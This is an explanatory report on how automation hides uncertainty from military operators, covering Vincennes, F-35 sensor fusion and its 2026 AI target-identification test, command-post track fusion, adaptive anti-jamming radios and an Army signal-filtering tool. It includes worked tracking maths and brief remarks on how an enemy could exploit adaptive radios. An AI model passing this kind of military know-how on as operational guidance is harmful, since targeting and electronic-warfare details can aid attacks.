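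Everyone in both crews knew that computers were processing the radar data, so neither accident involved people who were unaware of the automation. The renumbering of Flight 655 comes closest. If Cox is right about the captain's question, Rogers did not know that the software had renumbered the flight, even though he commanded the system and knew it well.

Both crews found it harder to tell where an item on the screen had come from. On *Vincennes*, a sailor's inference appeared as a tag on a radar track. In the F/A-18 case, interference showed up on the screen as a missile. Both crews' displays also left out information they needed. The large screens on *Vincennes* did not show altitude, and a Patriot battery had little information from other radars to check a label against.

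Momentary lapses are the hardest to establish. The supervisor on *Vincennes* may have forgotten that his device was still picking up signals from the airfield, and the tactical director may have forgotten that his batteries were on automatic. Either of them may instead never have properly understood the setting, which training would remedy. An operator who understands the setting but forgets it needs a reminder on the display or a design in which the setting changes with the task.

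The crews differed most in how far they relied on the computer. Patriot operators accepted the software's labels, as the army had taught them to. On *Vincennes* the senior officers believed trusted colleagues over the figures on their own consoles, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. The Defense Science Board proposed more human control for Patriot, but this would have changed little on *Vincennes*, where people already made the decisions and the correct altitude was available on the consoles.

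## Sensor fusion and AI target identification in the F-35

The *Vincennes* computer performed simple sensor fusion when it matched two ships' reports of Flight 655 and dropped one of the track numbers. The F-35, Lockheed Martin's single-seat stealth fighter, continuously fuses reports from many more sources, and its pilot works mainly from the merged result. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) lists five sensor systems on the aircraft: a radar, an electronic warfare system that listens for other radars, an infrared targeting camera, a set of six infrared cameras that together cover every direction, and a communications system that also helps identify other aircraft. Two datalinks bring in reports from elsewhere. The Multifunction Advanced Data Link (MADL) connects F-35s flying together, and the older Link 16 connects them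 with a wide range of other forces.

The sensors rarely detect the same things. Aviation Today (2018) reported an example from Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion. If 35 aircraft are flying near an F-35, its infrared cameras might detect all of them but measure only their directions, while the electronic warfare system might detect 22 and the radar six. Fusion has to match detections of the same aircraft so that the pilot sees 35 aircraft instead of 63 separate detections.

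Lemons and colleagues, who work for Lockheed Martin, describe software for this job that has no component trained on examples. In February 2026, the company announced a test flight that used a trained model alongside this software. The model's output reaches the pilot through the same fusion system, so its effect depends on how that system handles conflicting and repeated evidence.

### Deciding whether two reports describe one aircraft

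Software can compare two reports only once they use the same coordinates and refer to the same moment. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers half a kilometre in two seconds. A sensor that is misaligned by half a degree places an aircraft 40 km away about 350 metres to one side. In *Battle Group Gridlock*, Miller, Lee and colleagues describe an early remedy that the US Navy demonstrated aboard the carrier USS *John F. Kennedy* in 1983. A small computer compared the tracks that the carrier and a radar aircraft both held, and corrected the incoming reports so that the two sets lined up. The method aligns every unit to one chosen ship or aircraft, so an error in that unit's coordinates spreads to all the others.

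The software then applies a gate, which is a limit on how far apart two reports can be and still count as the same object. For a single measurement such as range, it calculates

*d* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the reported ranges and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their standard deviations, which describe the typical size of each sensor's random error. The result is the gap between the reports, measured in combined standard deviations.

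Suppose one sensor reports an aircraft at 40.0 km with a standard deviation of 0.1 km, and another reports one at 40.6 km with a standard deviation of 0.3 km. The combined standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.32 km, so the reports are 1.9 combined standard deviations apart. A gate of three standard deviations accepts them as one aircraft, even if there are two flying 600 metres apart.

A tighter gate would separate them, at a cost:

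| Gate, in standard deviations | Largest gap accepted | Genuine matches rejected | Reports at 40.0 and 40.6 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.47 km | about 13% | two aircraft |
| 2 | 0.63 km | about 5% | one aircraft |
| 3 | 0.95 km | about 0.3% | one aircraft |

When the gate rejects a correct match, the system may start a duplicate track, so designers must balance false splits (one aircraft shown as two) against false mergers (two aircraft shown as one). A pilot may notice a split because the two symbols sit close together and move in step, but a false merger looks like an ordinary aircraft.

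Real gates use several measurements at once. The software compares positions and velocities with

*d*² = (**x**₁ − **x**₂)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**x**₁ − **x**₂),

where **x**₁ and **x**₂ are lists of measurements and **S** is the sum of their covariance matrices, which record how uncertain each measurement is and how the errors vary together. The extra measurements help when two aircraft differ in direction or speed. They help less with fighters in close formation, which differ in neither.

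Several reports may fall inside several gates, so the software also has to choose among the possible pairings, a step called association. Suppose there are two existing tracks, at 40.0 and 40.5 km, and two new reports, at 40.3 and 40.9 km, all equally precise. Matching 40.0 with 40.3 and 40.5 with 40.9 gives a better overall fit than starting with the closest pair, 40.5 and 40.3, which would leave the other track with a report 0.9 km away. Many trackers therefore search for the best overall fit. In the F-35, a report that matches no existing track may start a new track.

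Two aircraft with sensors that measure only direction can locate a radar by taking bearings on it from different places and finding where the lines cross. If two radars are transmitting, the four lines cross at four points, two of which have no radar. The software needs another clue, such as the frequency of each signal, to discard the false locations.

### Merging the reports and losing the disagreement

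Once the software has accepted a pair, it can average the two ranges, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. The standard method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

*x* = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

*σ* = 1 / √(1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

The weights in the example are 100 for the first sensor and 11.1 for the second. The fused range is therefore (100 × 40.0 + 11.1 × 40.6) / 111.1, or about 40.06 km, with a standard deviation of 0.095 km. A tracker combines a prediction with a measurement in the same way, and the weight *K* on the second report here would be 0.1. If there is one aircraft and the two sensors' errors are independent, no other weighted average of the two reports has a smaller expected error.

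The formula for the fused error uses the two standard deviations but not the ranges, so the stated error does not reflect the 600-metre disagreement. It would still have been 0.095 km if both sensors had reported exactly 40.0 km. If there were really two aircraft, the pilot would see a single symbol with a stated error smaller than either sensor's, and the second aircraft would be more than five times that error away from the symbol.

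The software can recover some of this information by tracking the disagreement between the sensors over time. A single gap of 0.6 km, or 1.9 standard deviations, could easily be chance. But if the gap stays near 0.6 km over ten pairs of independent reports, its average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 km, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Either there are two aircraft or one sensor is misaligned. The software must keep the separate reports long enough to make this comparison, and the pilot learns of the doubt only if the display can show it.

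### Counting one report twice

Inverse-variance weighting assumes that each report brings new evidence, but on a network, a report can come back to the aircraft that sent it. Suppose the first sensor's reading of 40.0 km goes out over a datalink, and another aircraft adds it to its own picture and sends it back. If the software treats the returning copy as an independent measurement, the stated error falls by almost a third, to 1/√(100 + 100), or 0.07 km, even though no sensor has measured anything new. The range is still 40.0 km. With ten copies, the stated error would fall to 0.03 km.

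The false precision then affects the next gate. Suppose a third sensor, with a standard deviation of 0.1 km, reports the same aircraft at 40.35 km. With the original error of 0.1 km, this report is 2.5 combined standard deviations away and passes a three-deviation gate, but with the understated error of 0.03 km, it is 3.3 away and fails. The software may then display a second symbol for the same aircraft.

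The F-35's designers guarded against this by restricting what each jet sends out. According to Aviation Today, the aircraft builds its own picture from everything it has received, including reports from allies that Frey calls "rumors", but transmits only what its own sensors have measured. Other F-35s can then combine these measurements without counting the same one repeatedly. Frey said that pilots had successfully fired missiles in tests using only target data shared by other aircraft, which suggests that the shared data can be accurate.

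This rule prevents circular reporting, but an F-35 can still pass on its own errors, because a false track from its own sensors is still first-hand. The rule also does not govern how older aircraft use what they receive. Greg Lemons, the paper's lead author, told Aviation Today that the Link 16 standard leaves enough leeway for an apparently good message to confuse another aircraft's software. Lockheed Martin therefore checked both what the F-35 transmitted and what other aircraft would receive from it.

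### Attaching an identity

The F-35's fusion software also estimates each object's affiliation, general class and specific type, with a confidence for each. Lemons and colleagues do not give the formula, but the textbook approach is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose a contact starts out equally likely to be hostile or friendly. A hostile aircraft is four times as likely as a friendly one to produce the contact's radar signal, and three times as likely to produce its infrared signature. If the two clues are independent, the odds that the contact is hostile are 4 × 3, or 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

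A duplicate report distorts identifications as well as range estimates. If the software counts the radar signal twice, the odds rise to 48 to 1, a probability of 98%. This could matter for another F-35 feature, an assistant that checks identifications against the rules of engagement. The pilot programs the conditions, and the software reports when the sensor evidence and its confidence meet them. With a hypothetical threshold of 95%, the duplicate report alone would change an undeclared contact to a declared one.

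The electronic warfare system identifies a radar by comparing its signal with descriptions in a mission data file, a library that intelligence staff prepare before the flight. The accuracy of the identification therefore depends on the quality of the library. A signal may match nothing in it, or match several radars about equally well.

### What the pilot sees

An F-16 pilot had to combine much of the sensor data mentally. In Defense.info's *Scott “Shark” McLaren on F-35 Sensor Fusion*, a former F-16 pilot describes having the radar on one display, targeting data on another and sometimes the Link 16 picture on a third. Skaff (2013), a Lockheed Martin engineer, describes an intermediate design that put everything on one screen but cluttered the screen by keeping each sensor's tracks separate. The F-35 merges the tracks before showing them on a 20-by-8-inch touchscreen, and it projects flight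 and targeting information onto the helmet visor.

The older arrangement took more of the pilot's attention, but it let the pilot see when two sensors disagreed. If the radar showed one aircraft and the datalink showed two, the pilot saw both. The F-35's software normally resolves such disagreements before it draws the symbol.

Pilots can still see some of the data behind the merged picture. They can view infrared images directly, including in any direction through the helmet. Aviation Today reports that they can request specific information from the system or have it focus on particular targets. According to SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion*, they can also select a single sensor through a dedicated interface. In The National Interest's *Sensor Fusion*, a Lockheed Martin pilot says the display lets you "control what you see and what you don't".

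A pilot can choose a sensor or hide a category of symbols, but neither action shows why the software merged two reports. Lemons and colleagues do not describe any display of the pairings that the software rejected, or of how far the merged reports disagreed. A pilot who suspected that the software had wrongly merged two reports could examine the contact with the radar or the targeting camera, but would need some reason to suspect the error.

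Fusion also helps decide where the sensors point. About once a second, the software ranks every track and checks whether its position and identity are known well enough. If not, it requests more data, and a scheduler assigns a sensor to the request while keeping some capacity for searching. SLDinfo says this process usually directs the radar with little or no involvement from the pilot. Nearby contacts get priority over distant ones because the pilot will probably have to act on them sooner. This is a sensible use of limited sensors, but a vague symbol in the distance may reflect the software's priorities as much as the difficulty of detecting the object.

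### Split and false tracks in testing

The public test record of F-35 fusion is poor, and most of its detail is about ten years old. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s operational in July 2015, and DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, listed fusion among the deficiencies of the software they were running. The office's director, Michael Gilmore, told a U.S. House hearing that inadequate fusion, both within one aircraft and between aircraft, "continues to be a problem".

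The fullest account is in DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal year 2016. It covers Block 3i, the software version with which the Air Force declared its F-35s operational in August 2016. DOT&E called the fusion performance unacceptable. When all the sensors contributed, the software often split one aircraft into several tracks or created false ones. Early in development, test crews had dealt with this by switching off some of the sensors, which defeats the purpose of fusing them. The software also often showed several false ground tracks when only one radar was transmitting.

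Other tracks disappeared too soon. If the aircraft stopped receiving a signal, the track eventually timed out and dropped off the display, and the pilot could not recall it. Radars that guide missiles typically transmit only intermittently, so an air-defence site could disappear from the display while it was still there. When aircraft shared false tracks over MADL, the errors multiplied across the formation. Pilots said that flaws in how fused tracks were displayed reduced their awareness and added to their workload, although fusion was supposed to do the opposite.

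These faults arose in a complex system that was still in development, and they were visible enough for pilots and testers to report. They show how fusion can fail, but not that pilots followed false tracks without question. The workaround suggests that they did not, because the crews knew the merged picture was wrong and changed how they used the sensors.

Lockheed Martin tried to fix the duplicate tracks. Lemons and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the last few software versions of the main development phase had focused on display clutter, especially on ensuring that tracks were real and not duplicated. They also cited a 2017 exercise in which F-35s achieved a simulated kill ratio of 20 to 1. Such a ratio would be unlikely with a useless tactical picture, but it also depends on stealth, tactics and the skill of the opposing pilots, so it does not isolate the effect of fusion.

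No public test result shows whether the fixes worked. The F-35 completed its main operational test in September 2023, but the findings on combat effectiveness are in a classified report from February 2024, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. A later unclassified assessment, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, covers the 2025 fiscal year. It does not mention split or false tracks, but it describes continuing software instability. Pilots sometimes had to reset the mission systems in flight. The maintenance system could not log these resets automatically and pilots often failed to report them, so the reliability figures understated the problem. DOT&E also wrote that many of the 17 deficiency reports on one software version concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions.

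Fixes to fusion can be hard to carry over to a new sensor or component. Mitchell and Schuck, two Lockheed Martin specialists, explain in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* (2024) that engineers have to tune a practical fusion system to particular sensors and kinds of track. They give a modern fighter as an example of a system that may work very well within those limits. In 2016, DOT&E found that laboratories could not adequately reproduce background clutter or radar signals reflecting off terrain, so engineers had to verify most fixes in flight.

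### The 2026 AI identification test

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced on 23 February that it had flown an F-35 with a machine-learning model for identifying targets. The flight took place at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada as part of what the company calls Project Overwatch. The model worked on emitters, which are sources of radio-frequency signals such as radars and communications equipment. When the existing identification of an emitter was ambiguous, the model chose among the possible sources.

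The model's answer appeared on the pilot's display as what Lockheed Martin calls an "independent Combat ID". The company says this was the first time a tactical AI model had produced one in flight, and that the model improved the pilot's situational awareness and sped up decisions. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) adds that the model was small enough to run on the aircraft's own computers and that Lockheed Martin paid for the project itself, without an Air Force contract.

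After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model to recognise them and loaded the new version for the next flight. The retraining took minutes, and the whole process fitted into one mission-planning cycle. That speed could be valuable. Currently, according to Breaking Defense, aircraft collect unfamiliar signals, and a specialist Air Force wing analyses them and sends out updated mission data files. This can take months for older aircraft, but the wing can now do it in hours for a growing number of systems, so Lockheed Martin's advantage is smaller for those systems.

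The company released no accuracy figures, no count of the emitters or flights, and no comparison with pilots using the existing system. The flight shows that the model can run on the aircraft and deliver an identification to the cockpit. Faster decisions are an improvement only if the identifications are right often enough. The claims about awareness and decision speed need to be tested separately, for example in a simulator trial that is paused to question pilots about the situation.

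The company did not describe the symbol the pilot saw. "Independent" may mean that the model's answer appeared separately from the ordinary fused identity, which would let the pilot compare the two. If a later version feeds its answer into the fused identity instead, it will be embedded AI in the full sense. Pilots could then know the model was on board but be unable to tell whether it or the mission data file had labelled a contact "hostile".

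The two identifications may also not be statistically independent. If the model and the mission data file are both used to analyse the same signal from the same antenna, noise or deliberate deception in that signal can produce the same wrong answer from both. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement between a radio signal and an infrared image. Fusion software that multiplied their odds as if they were independent would count the same evidence twice, and so would a pilot who took two matching labels as confirmation.

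Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) raises the concern that unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do. Developers therefore have few good examples for training a model, and it may be unreliable against the aircraft that matter most. Semafor also cites a 2025 report warning that military AI can hallucinate. The equivalent in a classifier is a confident label for something that was not in its training data. A simple classifier can score only the types it was trained on, so it may give nearly all of the score for a new radar to a similar, familiar type. Developers can add an "unknown" category or a test for unfamiliar signals, but they have to set the threshold for it with the same scarce data.

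Secrecy also limits the mission data file, which can't include signals that nobody has recorded. An unfamiliar transmission may come from a new threat or from a well-known radar in a mode that its owner had reserved for wartime. A learned model might be better at identifying the known radar if it has learned features that persist across modes. But a library search can simply report that it found no match, whereas a classifier has to be built and tested to do so.

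Rapid retraining answers part of the concern, because crews can record a new signal on one flight and have the model recognise it on the next. However, it cannot help the first pilot to encounter the signal. It also depends on correct labels. If the automated tool mislabels a new emitter, retraining will build that error into the model within minutes. Learning a new class can also worsen a model's performance on old ones, so engineers would need to retest it on earlier signals before every release. These tests matter because DOT&E found that new F-35 software had broken functions that used to work. Without these tests, pilots would discover in flight that the model now identified a familiar signal differently.

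### Flagging conflicts in a command post

Some command-post software leaves more of these decisions to people. SitaWare Headquarters Fusion, from the Danish company Systematic, combines tracks from radars, sonars and other sensors into a picture for commanders at sea, in the air or in a joint headquarters. According to Defence Industry Europe, the software first compares the tracks' movements to find duplicates, then looks for conflicting tracks and alerts the user to them. The user can manually override the software's answer. Systematic says it has already used the technology at sea to follow civilian and military ships and pick out suspicious ones.

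An alert shows the operator some of the disagreement between sources that averaging removes. A staff officer who learns of a conflict can telephone one of the sources, wait for another radar sweep or leave the tracks separate for now. An F-35 pilot may have only seconds to respond while also flying the aircraft, so it is reasonable for the fighter's software to resolve more conflicts by itself, although it could still mark the doubtful ones.

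The override is useful only when the user has reason to doubt a track, and the alert depends on what the software is set to treat as a conflict. Two ships whose reports fall well inside the gate would produce no alert, nor would the two aircraft at 40.0 and 40.6 km. Setting the alert to catch smaller differences would produce more warnings about pairs of reports that come from one ship, and a busy watch officer might start dismissing them. Systematic says the tool reduces workload and makes the picture faster and more accurate, but the account gives no error rates and no figures for how often users override the software or how often those overrides are correct. Commanders who receive the finished picture may never learn that an officer dismissed a warning, unless the software passes the warning on with the track.

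## Radios that choose their own frequency and displays that hide signals

Armies use electronic warfare to find and disrupt an enemy's radio signals, often by jamming. A jammer transmits on the enemy's frequency so that receivers cannot pick out the wanted signal. A radio that automatically moves to a clearer frequency is a good defence, and the soldier using it may notice only that the message got through. But units commonly discover jamming through bad reception, so if the radio prevents bad reception, the unit needs another way to learn that it is being jammed.

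### Frequency lists and automatic links

In 2019 the US forces still managed most of their frequencies by hand. *Unmasking the Spectrum with Artificial Intelligence* (Florenzen, Shulkitas and Bair, 2019) describes staff working from Excel spreadsheets and lists, including one meant to stop friendly forces from interfering with each other. When interference occurs anyway, somebody has to notice it before a spectrum manager files a report and tries to diagnose the cause. This process is slow, but it starts with a person who knows that something is wrong. Florenzen and colleagues, all serving officers, expected it to fail against a capable enemy, because interference would be constant and staff could hardly tell friendly interference from hostile.

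High-frequency radio signals travel beyond the horizon by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and the frequencies that bounce well change through the day. Operators once had to try channels one after another, but automatic link establishment has long done this for them. Each radio has an address, much like a phone number, and when idle it scans a list of channels for calls. Radios also send short identifying signals called soundings. Any station that hears a sounding measures the share of bits that arrived wrong and stores it as a score for that channel and sender.

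Suppose station A's scores for station B show 2% of bits wrong at 7 MHz, 8% at 10 MHz and 30% at 4 MHz. When A's operator places a call, the radio tries 7 MHz first. If B answers, A confirms and the link is open. Otherwise, A tries 10 MHz.

No learned model is involved, but the score still records only how bad a channel is, not why. If an enemy jams 7 MHz, the error rate there rises and A calls on 10 MHz, just as it would if the ionosphere had changed.

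### Radios that sense the spectrum

A cognitive radio senses its surroundings and reconfigures itself to suit them. *JTRS advances 'Cognitive Radio' concept* (Osborn, 2012) quotes Brigadier General Michael Williamson, who ran the US military's programme for software-based radios, on radios that "automatically and invisibly adapt themselves to user needs and band conditions". So invisibility was part of the concept from early on. The central technique is dynamic spectrum access, in which the radio scans for unused frequencies, moves to one, and leaves when the channel's owner starts to transmit.

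Fixed rules can handle much of a radio's frequency selection, such as leaving any channel where the background energy exceeds a set level. A learned system can also look for patterns. Suppose a jammer sweeps through five channels in order, spending one second on each. A radio with the fixed rule leaves a channel only after the jammer arrives, and it may move to the channel the jammer will reach next. A radio using a model trained on recordings of such sweeps could predict the jammer's next step and switch to a channel the jammer has just left.

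Such a model, like the F-35's identification model, needs examples that are hard to get. European Security & Defence's *Trouble in the Spectrum* (2024) points out that America's opponents in recent decades rarely had sophisticated jammers, so developers must rely largely on simulated data, perhaps supplemented by signals collected in Ukraine.

### The Army's Advanced Dynamic Spectrum Reconnaissance system

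The best-known American example, Advanced Dynamic Spectrum Reconnaissance (ADSR), came out of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for machine-learning radios that could share crowded frequencies. A Vanderbilt University team won the top prize in the 2017 round and came second in 2018, according to the university's *Vanderbilt team ready for live DARPA spectrum challenge championship in L.A* (2019). Vanderbilt says it spun out a company called Xtremis in 2021 to sell the technology. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division began testing it that year under Pathfinder, an Army programme that pairs units with researchers.

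Axios' *AI startup Xtremis to plant proving ground in Northwest Arkansas* (2024) describes ADSR as using microphone-like instruments, spread over an area, to measure how much radio traffic there is in each frequency range. Jay Harrison, Xtremis's chief executive, said that the system does not decode conversations and that the same measurements could direct a friendly jammer to the frequency an enemy is using.

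Army Times' *Exoskeletons and unjammable radios* (2021) describes the original plan for what was then called the Advanced Dynamic Spectrum Radio, a lightweight attachment for existing Army radios. Its software would continually and automatically adjust frequency, bandwidth, power, error correction and modulation (the way a signal carries data). It would also decide which traffic went first, so a user's message might wait behind one the software had ranked higher. The developers estimated that the right solution could open up five times the available bandwidth.

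How much of this plan survived is not public. The people behind ADSR declined to give European Security & Defence more details, so its writer Thomas Withington offers an openly speculative account. In it, ADSR monitors the network for signs of jamming, such as traffic that suddenly becomes intermittent. It then either gives people options for reconfiguring the network or sends its recommendations to software that makes the changes. Operators who choose among options learn that something is wrong before the network changes, but they may never find out if the software makes the change directly.

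There is just as little information on what users see. In 2021 the developers had not yet built the interfaces. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers testing new AI-driven technology Europe* (2023) covers a November 2023 exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, but its photograph shows a soldier watching a system other than ADSR. The soldiers who used ADSR there were electronic-warfare specialists, and one of their officers stressed the value of real-time sensing for finding the enemy. They presumably had some view of what the sensors detected, though an infantry soldier with an ordinary radio may have had none.

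The 101st tested ADSR in April 2023 during a long-range air assault exercise in West Virginia, and also ran experiments at a training area in eastern Romania. Vanderbilt University's *AI-enabled technology developed by Vanderbilt, 101st Airborne deployed for training of NATO* (2023) reports that the April trial underscored the value of the Pathfinder programme. Neither the university nor the Army reported the share of messages delivered, the strength of the jamming, how ADSR compared with radios that lacked it, or what the soldiers noticed. An Army training command asked for ADSR at Hohenfels from September 2023, which suggests that somebody found it useful, but the public accounts of the trials give little evidence of how well it works.

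Accounts of ADSR's later status conflict. Axios reported in April 2024 that the Army was still testing the technology, but in June Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt and U.S. Army collaborate on Pathfinder Program* (2024) called the system "operational globally". That November, Xtremis (2024) announced two Army contracts worth more than $80 million in total. One pays for a place to test AI for the radio spectrum, and the other for algorithms that identify devices in the spectrum and coordinate their use of it. Xtremis has since won a place on a very broad Missile Defense Agency contract (Xtremis, 2026). No public trial results for ADSR appear to have followed those of 2023.

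### How a good connection can hide a jammer

Suppose an enemy jams two of a radio's five channels. A radio that picks a channel at random for each message delivers about 60 messages in 100. An adaptive radio loses a message or two, detects the interference and stays on the three clear channels, so it might deliver 98.

Suppose the user is used to losing two messages in 100, and suspects jamming when at least three of the last ten have failed. The chance of three or more failures in ten messages is about 83% with the random radio and less than 0.1% with the adaptive one. The adaptive radio gets far more messages through under jamming, so its user has almost no chance of noticing the attack from lost messages.

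The difference grows as the enemy jams more channels, if one clear channel can carry all the traffic:

| Channels jammed, out of five | Random radio delivers | Adaptive radio delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all | nearly all |
| 1 | 80% | nearly all |
| 2 | 60% | nearly all |
| 3 | 40% | nearly all |
| 4 | 20% | nearly all |
| 5 | none | none |

The random radio's user gets several warnings before the link fails, while the adaptive radio's user goes from a good connection to none without warning. When four channels are jammed, the adaptive radio has only one left, but its user still has a good connection and sees no reason to get a backup ready.

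Real radios fall between these extremes. Many military sets hop between frequencies up to thousands of times a second and use error correction to repair the gaps, so they already conceal light jamming. An adaptive radio left with only one usable channel would probably slow down, and someone sending video would notice. The arithmetic also covers only how the radios behave. No published experiment appears to have tested whether users of adaptive radios recognise jamming less often than other users, so the claim that they would is an inference.

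An operator with clear reception has no reason to check for jamming or look for its source. The traditional test for an operator who hears noise is to disconnect the antenna. If the noise stops, it was coming from outside, and the operator reports possible jamming. *'Space kits' help Soldiers recognize jamming on comms devices, networks* (Kimmons, 2017) describes how soldiers who recognise interference with their satellite navigation can use the same receiver to find its direction, which gives their commander the chance to attack the jammer.

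An enemy might also exploit a radio that always switches to the clearest channel. European Security & Defence notes that Warsaw Pact forces would probably have left some NATO links unjammed during the Cold War in order to listen to them. An enemy could likewise jam four of the five channels and listen to the fifth. The adaptive radio would send nearly all its messages on that channel, compared with a fifth for the random radio. Encryption would protect the content of the messages but would not hide the transmitter's position.

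An adaptive radio has to detect interference in order to avoid it, so it has better information about it than the user does. If it logged the time, place and frequency of every move, a headquarters could compare logs from many radios and estimate where the jammer was. Florenzen and colleagues wanted automation that could sense interference, display it and eventually adjust friendly systems. Users would still be spared the interference, while the staff would learn more about it than they ever had from field complaints.

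Automatic frequency changes can also confuse friendly staff. *Army spectrum-sensing technology to help units avoid detection* (Douglas, 2021) describes a tool that separates friendly signals from hostile or unauthorised ones by comparing detected signals with a database of assigned frequencies. A radio that has left its assigned frequency could appear hostile or unauthorised unless the database records the change.

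### Soldiers who took jamming for a fault

Soldiers miss jamming even on ordinary equipment. Captain Zeke Clayson, who ran training-centre instruction for the Army's space command, told Kimmons that when their satellite navigation was jammed, units often "immediately assume it's an equipment issue or an operator issue." He had seen this degrade a whole brigade's operations. His instructors could teach soldiers the signs in about 20 minutes.

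Recognising that jamming has ended can be just as difficult. C4ISRNET's *Here's why the Army needs resilient communications* (2018) describes an exercise in which jamming cut off contact between the scattered members of an infantry platoon, who then had to bunch together. The attack lasted about 15 minutes, but the platoon had switched off its equipment and could not tell when it was over.

The clearest recent evidence comes from Ivy Mass, a large 4th Infantry Division exercise held in Colorado in May 2026. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) reports that the opposing force did best when it degraded the division's communications without cutting them off completely. Soldiers who knew they were under attack turned on their sensing equipment, but those who at first suspected a fault spent their time troubleshooting and did not think to use it. Lieutenant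 Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said that this doubt helped his side more than a complete shutdown would have.

This finding suggests that a mediocre adaptive radio could make matters worse by turning an obvious outage into the kind of mild, puzzling trouble that misled soldiers at Ivy Mass. A very good one would keep messages moving and spare soldiers the troubleshooting. The platoon in the 2018 exercise might have stayed safely spread out if its radios had found a clear frequency.

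In *Emulating the invisible threat*, Feeney (2026) writes that soldiers at the Ivy Mass exercise sent hundreds of reports about overcoming interference, compared with the usual two or three per exercise. The exercise involved far more disruption than usual. The Army had also fitted vehicles with devices that imitated jamming inside the cables, and a team leader explained to the vehicle commanders exactly what the devices were doing. The increase shows that soldiers will report interference they know about, but not how many would have recognised it unprompted.

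In all these cases soldiers failed to recognise an attack or its end, which is different from not knowing that AI was at work. No published study appears to have surveyed radio users on whether they knew that software had changed their frequency.

### The display that removes unimportant signals

Electronic-warfare specialists look for the signals that radio users want to avoid, and they often see too many. *Artificial Intelligence improves Soldiers' electronic warfare user interface* (Jones-Bonbrest, 2019) describes an AI tool the Army was developing that year to make their screens less crowded. Sergeant First Class Steven Schoyen told Jones-Bonbrest that while an operator works out what one set of signals means, three or four more may appear, along with noise and erroneous data. Civilian phones and satellites add to the clutter.

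The model evaluates each source by its behavior over time, its movement and the characteristics of its signal. It then ranks the signals by importance, and the soldier can choose to hide the less important ones. Specialists helped the developers by mapping out the steps they use to sort signals themselves. In early laboratory tests, the tool significantly cut the time soldiers needed to build a shared picture of the battlefield and reduced their workload.

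Rob Monto, who directed the emerging technologies office behind the project, said the AI could tell which signals were unimportant "with extreme accuracy". The article gives no figure, and different measures of accuracy can give very different results. If 20 of 1,000 signals are hostile and the model judges 95% of each kind correctly, it hides 931 harmless signals and one hostile one, leaving 68 on the screen. The developer could truthfully say that 99.9% of the hidden signals were harmless, although the model had hidden 5% of the hostile signals.

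The filter may still be worth using, because a tired operator with 1,000 signals on the screen could easily miss more than one of the 20. A fair test would count the hostile signals that operators miss with and without the filter, but the published results cover only time and workload.

The model may also mistakenly hide the signals an enemy would most like to conceal. Vandiver (2023) notes that Russian troops made themselves easy targets early in the war in Ukraine by using mobile phones. A filter that had learned to treat phones as civilian clutter could have hidden those troops. A model that gave more weight to movement might have detected them, because forty phones travelling together along a military road move differently from commuters' phones.

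An operator who switches on the filter knows it exists and can switch it off to see everything again, which is better than having a fused track whose separate reports no longer exist. But the filtered screen gives the operator no obvious reason to check for hidden signals, and switching off the filter brings back all the clutter. An operator who takes over a console mid-shift may not know that a colleague left the filter on. Even one who knows may be unable to tell which signals are missing or why the model ranked them low. Showing a count of hidden signals would help a little, but regularly showing a random sample of them would help more, because operators could catch a pattern of mistakes.

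### What newer systems show their users

The Army is still seeking more automation. Breaking Defense's *Army issues broad appeal to industry for electromagnetic spectrum solutions* (2026) reports that in February the Army requested systems that can jam, sense and protect signals, which one colonel summed up as "spectrum operations at machine speed". *'Radio Rodeo' leverages C5ISR Center expertise, facilities to improve NGC2 tech* (Feeney, 2026) describes Army tests in March and April of how well radios from more than half a dozen companies withstood jamming. It mentions no measure of what users understood about the interference. In Shephard Media's *AI-enhanced combat radios*, which the Finnish manufacturer Bittium sponsored, a Bittium director suggests that AI could choose and adjust channels "on the fly". The company wants a conscript with six months' service to be able to use its radios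 easily.

Other projects give soldiers more information about the spectrum. Algorithms under development for the Army's new command network are supposed to show users whether a system has failed or someone is disrupting it, which is what the soldiers at Ivy Mass needed to know. The Army also wants $34.2 million for 60 systems that show a unit its own emissions in real time, according to *Army Requests Increased Funding for EW, SIGINT Technologies in Fiscal 2027* (Collins, 2026). Douglas wrote that soldiers could not see their own emissions at all in 2021. A commander with such a display could check whether an automatic reduction in power had made the unit harder to find.

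Some new radio software also visibly involves the soldier. Wraith Shield, which the manufacturer L3Harris announced in May 2026, uses AI to detect and classify drone signals through soldiers' existing radios. It passes the result to the soldier, who can press a button to disrupt the drone, according to DataShapes AI (2026), which supplies the AI. Breaking Defense's *'All about time'* describes an Army prototype that would write the code for a new radio signal after a soldier asked for one in speech or text. Soldiers may not understand how either tool works, but they would almost certainly know they were using it.

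Brigadier General Johnny Davis, who oversaw the 2018 exercise, wanted an alert when someone was jamming a unit and radios that changed frequency as smoothly as a smartphone changes networks. A radio can do both, but an alert at every change would soon become a nuisance. If a radio changed frequency 200 times a day because of ordinary congestion and five times because of jamming, fewer than 3% of its alerts would be about jamming. It could instead alert the user when several nearby radios left the same frequency at once, or when only one clear channel remained.

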